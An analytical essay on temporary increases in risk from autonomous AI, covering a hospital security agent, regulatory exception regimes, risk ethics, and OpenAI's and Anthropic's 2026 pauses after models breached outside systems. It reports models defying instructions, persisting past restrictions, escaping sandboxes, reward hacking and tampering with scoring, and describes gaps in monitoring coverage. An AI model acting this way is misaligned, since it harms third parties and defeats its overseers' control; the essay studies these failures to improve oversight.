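Errors in a reactor model also partly cancel out when it is used to compare risk before and after a change. According to the NRC, earlier studies found that uncertainty has relatively little effect on decisions about repair periods, because the plant faces the same kinds of accident before and after the change, only for longer or with less protection. Giving an AI agent more freedom, however, can make new kinds of accident possible. An agent that could only propose isolations could not have shut down an office by mistake, so its record contains no evidence about how often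 it would do so if it could carry them out itself.

Testing can narrow the range only slowly. To be 95% confident that the agent wrongly isolates fewer than 1 machine in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 staged isolations without an error, and the staged attacks would have to resemble real ones. With 15 office machines infected every hour, the agent would isolate 720 in 48 hours. Even at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, it would have about a 50% chance of making at least one mistake.

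An attacker adds a further difficulty, because an intruder who learns that the agent is acting alone may choose that moment to deceive it, whereas a storm doesn't arrive because a pump is out. The NRC recognises this limit in a related procedure for changes with a minimal effect on safety. *Guidelines for Characterizing the Safety Impact of Issues* (Zoulis and Kichline, 2021) excludes changes to a plant's security from that procedure, as an example of changes whose effect a risk model can't assess directly. The same limit applies to a hospital under attack.

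Small risks can also add up across organisations. If a thousand hospitals each add a 0.06% chance of a serious error, there is a 45% chance of at least one, assuming the errors are independent. If the hospitals all use the same model and it has a hidden flaw, the errors may instead happen all at once. No hospital can see either danger in its own figures. Only a regulator, or the company that supplies the agent, could keep track of the total risk.

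The hospital can still calculate the worst case, a method the NRC accepts when a plant has no adequate model. With a limit of 30 office machines an hour, the agent could isolate at most 1,440 machines in 48 hours. If each wrong isolation causes an hour of disruption, at most 1,440 hours would be lost. The hospital could reduce that to 200 hours by stopping the agent after every 200 isolations until a person has confirmed that they were justified. The hospital can set this limit without estimating how likely the agent is to fail, but the limit holds only if software outside the agent enforces it and patients don't depend on any of the office machines.

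The 0.06% figure is therefore most useful for comparing proposals and keeping count of them. Treating it as a measurement would be a mistake, and a rise in risk that is acceptable only if the figure is correct is probably not acceptable. If the true raised rate were 10% a month, the same 48 hours would add 0.66%, more than twice the hospital's limit for the whole year.

### Who may authorise a rise

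At an American reactor, the operator asks for a longer repair period and the NRC decides. An emergency may not leave time for this, so federal regulations (10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y)) let the operator depart from its licence if it must act immediately to protect the public and sees no adequate way to do so within the licence. A licensed senior operator must approve the action first, and the plant must tell the NRC within an hour.

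The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A provider must normally show that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, a process called conformity assessment. Article 46 lets a national market surveillance authority allow a particular system into use before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting life, health or key infrastructure. The permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues.

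Article 46 lets the provider avoid the usual wait, but the authority can give permission only if it concludes that the system meets the technical requirements. The authority must also inform the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If the Commission then finds the permission unjustified, the authority must withdraw it.

In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can use a system first and request permission during or just after its use. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced. This gives them a strong incentive to use the exception only when they have a good case, but discarding the results cannot undo an arrest or evacuation that has already happened.

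Most of the duties that Article 46 would suspend don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, *The National Law Review* reported that month. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. For many of those products, the exceptions in those laws apply instead of Article 46. The Act's preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure, so the hospital's agent may never need an exception. In that case, the hospital would have to write its own rule.

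The US military's rule leaves more to one person's judgement. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, before development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews, but not the legal review, in cases of "urgent military need". Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The directive doesn't cover AI agents for cyber operations.

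| Situation | Who decides | What the exception leaves in force | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer repair at a US reactor | NRC | Layered safeguards and safety margins | Engineers finish the repair or the plant shuts down |
| Emergency at a US reactor | Licensed senior operator | Duty to protect the public; report within an hour | When the emergency no longer requires it |
| Early use under Article 46 | National authority | Technical requirements | After a limited period |
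| Urgent use under Article 46 | Police or civil protection | Duty to request permission without delay | At once, if the authority refuses |
| Waiver under Directive 3000.09 | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Legal review | No end date in the waiver clause |

The military waiver is the weakest model for a temporary rise. Urgency is judged when someone grants the waiver, but the weapon may remain in use long afterwards. The reactor emergency rule suits the hospital better. It lets a trained person on site act within seconds, but only for a stated purpose, and someone outside the plant learns of it almost immediately.

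### Imposing risk on people who haven't agreed to it

None of these procedures involves consulting the people who would be harmed if something went wrong. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that this leaves out a moral question that comparing total risk cannot answer. His *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from the view that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by other people's actions. The right can't be absolute, because driving a car or heating a house exposes others to some danger, and society could not function if everyone could veto such risks.

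Hansson argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. I accept a small danger from your driving because you accept one from mine, and we both benefit from being able to drive. The danger to me isn't justified merely because the total benefit to everyone else is greater.

A rise in risk can therefore pass the break-even test but fail Hansson's. Suppose a higher permission would prevent two injuries among surgical patients but cause one in intensive care, reducing the total by one. If the hospital makes the same trade in every attack, intensive-care patients bear the added risk each time while other patients benefit. The rise would be easier to defend if the danger fell on different wards at different times, or if the hospital gave intensive care extra protection, such as a nurse with paper records beside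 each bed.

In a later paper, *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis* (2007), Hélène Hermansson and Hansson distinguish between the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who make the decisions about it. They ask, among other things, whether the exposed people have any say, whether they know about the risk, and whether the decision-maker profits from it. In the hospital, most patients do benefit from a working network, which counts in favour of the permission. But patients have no say, some are unconscious, and the security manager who decides may mainly want to avoid blame for the attack.

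Nobody can consult patients at two in the morning, but the hospital can consult their representatives months earlier, when it decides which permissions staff may raise and which wards need extra protection. It can also tell patients afterwards. Judging whether the system is fair is harder, because Hansson's criterion doesn't settle what counts as fair and people who run a system tend to think it is. The criterion also becomes much more demanding as more people are exposed to the risk. A patient at least has a relationship with the hospital, but someone on another continent may gain nothing from a risk that an AI developer takes.

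The NRC's safety goals offer some protection of this kind by limiting the risk from a nuclear plant to 0.1% of the other risks the public faces. A limit on the risk any one person must bear prevents the worst unfairness, even if it doesn't amount to consent.

### How a temporary rise becomes permanent

All these arguments assume that the rise in risk ends. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, give reasons to doubt that it will. They use a method from safety engineering that treats accidents as failures of control rather than of parts. An action meant to keep a system within safe limits can be unsafe if it is omitted, taken when it shouldn't be, taken at the wrong time, or continued for the wrong length of time. A temporary permission that nobody withdraws is unsafe because it lasts too long, even if granting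 it was right.

One cause is good luck. Barrett and colleagues describe organisations that relax a safeguard after a period without accidents because they take that period as proof that they never needed it. The hospital's figures show how weak this proof is. If the agent's serious-error rate is 1% a month, the hospital has an 89% chance of getting through a year without a serious error. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is 99%, so a year without a serious error hardly helps to distinguish the two rates. The hospital would need about 25 such years to rule out the higher rate with 95% confidence.

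Dependence is another cause. People may see that they should restrict an AI system but be unwilling to because it saves money, other work now relies on it, or they have staked their reputation on it. Suppose the hospital keeps the higher permission for three months and cuts the night shift from two people to one. Restoring approval would then mean hiring someone, even though nobody decided to make the permission permanent.

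Meanwhile, the original assessment goes out of date. The supplier updates the agent, the hospital connects new equipment, and the people who knew why the permission was temporary move to other jobs. Barrett and colleagues draw on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who found that control systems often decay like this until some ordinary event exposes several weaknesses at once. Investigators then tend to address only that event, not the decay that led to it.

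This analysis explains how the drift could happen, but it doesn't measure how often it does. Barrett and colleagues analysed one simple arrangement, a person controlling a system that contains AI, and applied the analysis to a hypothetical case in which an intelligence agency monitors chat messages. They recommend regular audits and a formal check before any change to the system. Those would help the hospital notice that a permission was no longer needed, but somebody would still have to act on the finding.

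### Making sure that it ends

With automatic expiry, the hospital's software returns the permission to its old, safer level after 48 hours unless someone renews it, so nobody has to act to revoke it. The agent must not be able to change the clock. Staff should get a warning several hours ahead, because a sudden return to manual approval during an attack could leave dozens of requests waiting.

An expiry date is a weak limit if renewal is easy. Under the US National Emergencies Act, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has continued it. The president, whose emergency powers depend on renewal, only has to issue a brief notice to renew.

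Renewal should therefore be harder than the original decision. The duty manager might raise the permission once, but an extension would need approval from someone who neither runs the security team nor saves money from the agent's work, such as the chief medical officer. The request should give the total added risk since the first day, which after three extensions would be 0.24%, rather than just the 0.06% from the latest extension. An absolute limit also helps. Operators of some American reactors can calculate repair periods from the plant's current condition, but these can never exceed 30 days, however low the calculated risk.

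A cumulative cap stops a series of separate rises from having the same effect as a permanent one, but only if every rise is measured from the same starting point. Zoulis and Kichline measure a change against a plant that fully complies with its licence, even if the real plant already falls short, and give no credit for compensatory measures in that calculation. If the hospital instead measured each rise from the level reached after the previous one, it could double the agent's error rate four times, from 0.1% to 1.6% a month, and describe every step as a modest change.

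A cap can rule out a rise in risk that would be justified. A hospital that has used up its 0.3% by October may face a worse attack in November, when the permission would prevent far more harm than it causes. Refusing it just to stay under the cap would be foolish. But the hospital's board should have to approve going over the cap and give its reasons in writing, because five rises in ten months most likely mean that the hospital has too few approvers.

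For the ransomware attack, the authorisation could fit on one page:

| Item | What the hospital writes down |
|---|---|
| Permission | The agent may isolate office machines without approval |
| Purpose | To contain the present attack while approvers can't keep up |
| Limits | 30 machines an hour; a person checks after every 200 |
| Added risk | About 0.06%, leaving 0.24% for the year |
| End | After 48 hours, or when the attack is over if that is sooner |
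| Early end | The logs fail, the agent's software changes or the technician leaves |
| Who may start it | The duty manager, once |
| Who may extend it | The chief medical officer |
| Review | Within three days, by someone from outside the hospital group's security team |

The hospital should fill in everything it can before an attack, including the names, so that the duty manager only has to confirm the purpose and start the timer. Outside approval then causes no delay during the emergency, because the outsider has already agreed to the terms.

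The reviewer should first check the agent's actual access to confirm that the permission ended, since a form can record an expiry that the software never carried out. The reviewer should also compare the number of wrong isolations with the number the hospital expected. If staff expected five and found forty, the next authorisation should start from forty, even if none of them hurt anyone.

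## Judging decisions that AI developers made in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026 after their models got into other organisations' computers without permission. A pause lowers the hazard rate while it lasts, so it is easy to justify on safety grounds. Restarting is harder to justify, because it raises the hazard rate again and the company has to show that the pause made the work safer.

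Readers can judge each decision by asking the same six questions: how it changed the risk, what benefit the company expected, whether anyone estimated the risk, whether a safer option existed, what limit applied, and what happened afterward. The table shows what the two companies stopped and what they did before restarting.

| What the developer stopped | For how long | What it did before restarting |
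|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff access to a long-running model | Not published | Added monitoring and tested it on replays of earlier failures |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models (August) | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Strengthened isolation, monitoring and alignment training |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models (September) | 11 days | Repaired weaknesses that its own AI agents had found |
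| Anthropic: cyber evaluations by outside partners (August) | About a month at most | Asked partners to commit to a set of safety practices |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning (August) | Several weeks, with some still stopped on 31 August | Added an automatic monitor |

### Restoring access to a long-running model

OpenAI built a model that could work alone for days on hard problems, and it had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. In one case it published results on a public website, although staff had told it to share them only inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company's tests had not revealed this behaviour beforehand, so it withdrew the model from the staff who were using it.

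OpenAI then trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session, not just single actions, and can halt the session. In July, it announced that it had restored limited access. The main benefit it claimed was learning about failures that real use exposes and tests miss.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures. The safeguards caught considerably more of the model's unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It didn't publish how many cases it replayed or what share the monitor caught, so outsiders can't estimate the remaining risk. OpenAI's judgment that the misses were minor is also open to dispute, since one was a failed attempt to get into other employees' machines.

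After several weeks of renewed use, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards, but this is only weak evidence that such failures are rare. Even if one happened every two months on average, there would be a 63% chance of having none in a given four weeks.

The case for restoring access relied heavily on monitoring, and outsiders soon found problems with OpenAI's monitoring in general. Two nonprofit groups that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, examined the system as it stood on 21 July. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that they also estimated that only 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's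 stronger models was eligible for monitoring. If bad actions are spread evenly across that traffic, a monitor that catches 90% of the bad actions in the eligible portion would catch only 68% to 85% of the total.

None of this shows that the long-running model went unnoticed. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't checked. Restoring access in stages after specific repairs was reasonable, though a longer series of replays would have been safer and produced usable figures. OpenAI kept access narrow, but this limit was incomplete because OpenAI named no end date and no number of failures that would make it withdraw the model again.

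### OpenAI's restarts in August and October

The July breach of Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, which OpenAI monitored less closely than its internal deployments and major training runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on those two areas because it considered them the most dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, judging by later tests, the production safeguards of the time would have prevented the breach. If so, the company already had adequate protection but hadn't applied it to the evaluation. OpenAI also acknowledged in its technical report on the breach that some early signs could have prompted a faster response.

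On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities, meaning roughly that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed the two-week training pause.

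The company used the time to improve its safeguards, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes it as saying this came at "great cost". Monitoring alone now uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default, but OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so an agent could keep running for an hour before anyone stopped it.

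OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This may not have been the same run that restarted in August. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training again.

According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI cut many of its training systems' connections to the internet after the Hugging Face breach but kept some for measurement, logging and authentication. During the September pause, it set AI agents to attack these defences, and they found vulnerabilities in almost all the remaining services.

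The pause ended on 1 October, although the public didn't learn this until 23 October. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company justified restarting by citing its repairs and saying its testers had found no internet route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A route that takes more effort could still exist, which matters because the company's models had become known for persistence.

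OpenAI also adopted a safer option that people had long urged, and now trains its most advanced models without access to the live internet, using stored copies of web pages and simulated websites. In September, an OpenAI security engineer had complained that almost every post he wrote drew five to ten comments telling the company to disconnect its models. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), he thought these critics didn't understand how many tools and resources training requires.

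Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler also doubted that disconnecting was worthwhile for a company acting alone, because research teams would have to move into the data centres. His objection applies to disconnecting entire data centres, but OpenAI disconnected only the environments in which its models train, so its staff didn't have to move.

OpenAI could probably have done more of this before 28 August. It already knew that its models could break out of an isolated environment by exploiting an unknown flaw, so it had good reason to attack the remaining connections the way it did in September. That would have delayed the largest run further, perhaps by a few weeks. A risk estimate would have helped OpenAI weigh that delay, but the company published none.

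The October restart was better supported, though it still has no clear limit. OpenAI will keep its training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company hasn't said what those safeguards would be. An indefinite restriction is safer than an indefinite permission, but without criteria agreed beforehand, commercial pressure could determine when it ends.

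### Anthropic's selective pauses

Stopping cyber evaluations is an awkward way to reduce risk, because a company needs them to find out how dangerous its models are. Anthropic stopped cyber evaluations after disclosing on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, in an outside evaluator's environment that should have been closed to the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported another incident from its own tests.

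Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what changed before the evaluations resumed. The company now asks partners to keep evaluations offline by default, check that each one is isolated before running it, state clearly what the model may do, and monitor it live. It also pauses less work at once than a general halt would. By 31 August, most of its reinforcement learning had resumed, while some high-risk environments remained paused until a person reviewed them and others until a better monitor was ready. Restarting the less dangerous work first follows the same reasoning as grading a hospital agent's permissions.

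Anthropic did publish a risk assessment, but it rated the risk in words rather than numbers, so the rating can't be used in a break-even test. In mid-August, the company raised its rating for catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. The assessment also covered only the period to 15 July, before Anthropic discovered the three incidents.

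On the day it published that report, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed the several-week pause in higher-risk training. The two statements are compatible if the first referred to a general pause, but anyone who read only the first would have had the wrong impression.

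The strongest criticism is that Anthropic was slow to detect the incidents. In a follow-up letter to the company, the office of US Representative Casar pointed out that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its records only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office argued that there is nothing in Anthropic's account to suggest that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

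Anthropic largely concedes the point, acknowledging that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records, and only afterwards. In a later assessment of the incidents, it also admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Because Anthropic found the incidents three months late, a month without any detected incidents would not justify restarting.

The failure is more striking because Anthropic had already been slowing down for safety. In February, it discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of *reward hacking*, or getting a high score without doing the task properly. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and let each team return to its old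 work only after the team met strict criteria.

These decisions had clearer limits than most of those made in the summer. For example, Anthropic had to recertify each repaired environment before using it. But the first incident happened in the same month as the freeze, in an outside evaluation that the effort didn't cover. Both companies had strengthened safeguards on the work they considered most dangerous, and their models then caused harm during evaluations, where safeguards were weaker.

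### Giving a dangerous model to defenders first

Developers sometimes raise risk deliberately. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met its "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, and decided to release the model anyway. Ordinary users would get a version that refuses advanced cyber work. A small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions first, followed by more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. The expected benefit is that defenders will find and repair flaws before attackers with similar tools can exploit them.

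Limiting the number of testers matters because the risk grows faster than the benefit. If each tester adds a 0.01% chance a month (an invented figure) of a leak that leads to a severe attack, 50 testers add about 0.5% a month, and 1,000 add nearly 10%. But 1,000 testers won't find 20 times as many flaws as 50, because they will often find the same ones.

A developer can also get part of the benefit without giving anyone access, by searching widely used software itself and reporting what it finds. OpenAI did this by accident in the autumn. Its agents were attacking OpenAI's own defences when they found a serious flaw in Brotli, a common tool for compressing data. Brotli's maintainers had corrected the underlying mistake in their source code in February but hadn't issued a new version, so users were still exposed. The maintainers released one after OpenAI told them about the danger. Defenders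 gain from such discoveries only when repairs reach the people who need them. OpenAI can't search every organisation's private systems, however, so there is still some reason to give defenders access.

OpenAI's own tests were encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to elicit forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, someone who made 12 independent attempts would still have about a 66% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once, which is why OpenAI has further safeguards. In another test, models faced extremely hard tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding computers. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

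On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute published a less reassuring result from testing an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a simulated attack on targets outside its task without being asked, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

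The two sets of tests measured different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether Astra is better behaved than Sol. OpenAI counted attempts and the institute counted completed attacks, so Astra may have scored worse on the institute's tests partly because it is more skilful. The situations also differed, and a model that behaves well in one may not in another. For outsiders, completed attacks matter most. The institute's figures show how much the release depends on the model's safeguards, but not how often the released model would complete attacks with those safeguards on.

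Starting with a small group of testers was therefore sensible, but the case for expanding the group should depend on what they achieve. OpenAI would need to publish how many flaws the testers found, how many of those flaws led to fixes that reached users, and how often the safeguards stopped something dangerous.

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

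### Accepting risk because of rivals

Both companies have reserved the right to accept more risk because of what their competitors do. Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

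OpenAI added its own clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The clause says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised not to do this lightly and to keep its safeguards at "a level more protective", according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, so the clause may change.

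The argument for such clauses is that a careful developer's pause may simply hand the lead to a careless one. Say the careful developer has a 2% chance of causing a disaster if it carries on, and 1% if it pauses to improve its safeguards, while its rival has a 5% chance. These figures are invented. If the only danger comes from whoever is ahead, a pause reduces the danger as long as the chance of losing the lead is below

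(2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 25%

A company a year ahead can easily justify a three-month pause on this basis, but one a month ahead probably can't. This is the reasoning behind Anthropic's condition about a significant lead.

The calculation changes if every system adds its own danger. The rival's 5% is then present with or without a pause, so a pause reduces the total from about 7% to 6%, however small the lead. The breaches of 2026 were dangers of this kind, because an agent can break into another company's computers whether or not its developer is ahead. A company could still argue that by falling behind it would lose the money and influence it needs to make AI safer, but it would have to show that this loss outweighs the danger the company adds.

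Critics see OpenAI's clause as a sign that competition is pushing developers to release models faster with weaker protection. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rivals partly answers this concern. But a company can't see all of its rivals' safeguards, and it has a financial reason to underestimate them. If two companies each underestimate the other's safeguards, both could lower their standards in turn while each believes it is the more careful one.

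The summer's events suggest that a company can sometimes pause alone. OpenAI stopped some training while Anthropic was saying that it didn't need a general pause, even though both companies were preparing to go public. However, OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days. Bostrom puts current leads at a few months, so these pauses were probably too short to make OpenAI lose a lead, and they are weak evidence of whether it would accept a pause long enough to do so.

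Anthropic would prefer the whole industry to slow down together under a lawful and verifiable arrangement. No company would then lose its place by slowing down, which would remove the competitive reason for accepting risk. Until such an arrangement exists, companies can take the precautions that require little time, and many of the ones they adopted after the breaches had been available before.

### Why outcomes don't settle the question

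The September incident is a reason to look more closely at OpenAI's decision to restart in August, but it doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, because even a careful restart can go badly. If a careful restart had a 20% chance of an incident within a month and a careless one had a 50% chance, someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now be about 71% confident that the restart was careless.

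Nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. If OpenAI had waited until October, it might have avoided the incident, or it might have found the same weakness later with a more capable model. The second possibility is a version of the argument that early accidents teach useful lessons. If OpenAI had never paused, there might have been several incidents or none. The benefit of a pause is the accidents it prevents, which nobody can count.

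An experiment at Anthropic comes closest to showing the alternative. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating, a type of environment the company tries to remove. In simulations, the model broke out of its restrictions, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave as much.

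Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents, and the experiment supports this. But it doesn't show how many incidents the April freeze prevented, because the researchers concentrated on flawed environments that would normally have been a small part of the training. It also isn't a reason to dismiss the real incidents, which happened despite the quality control.

Most of the evidence about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. When METR and Redwood Research inspected OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The public record may therefore leave out weak decisions that caused no visible harm and good ones that nobody thought worth announcing.

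A forecast would make the next restart easier to judge. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. That documentation could include the number of escapes the company expects over the next six months and the number at which it would stop. Outsiders could then compare the forecast with what happened, without guessing what would have happened under a different decision.
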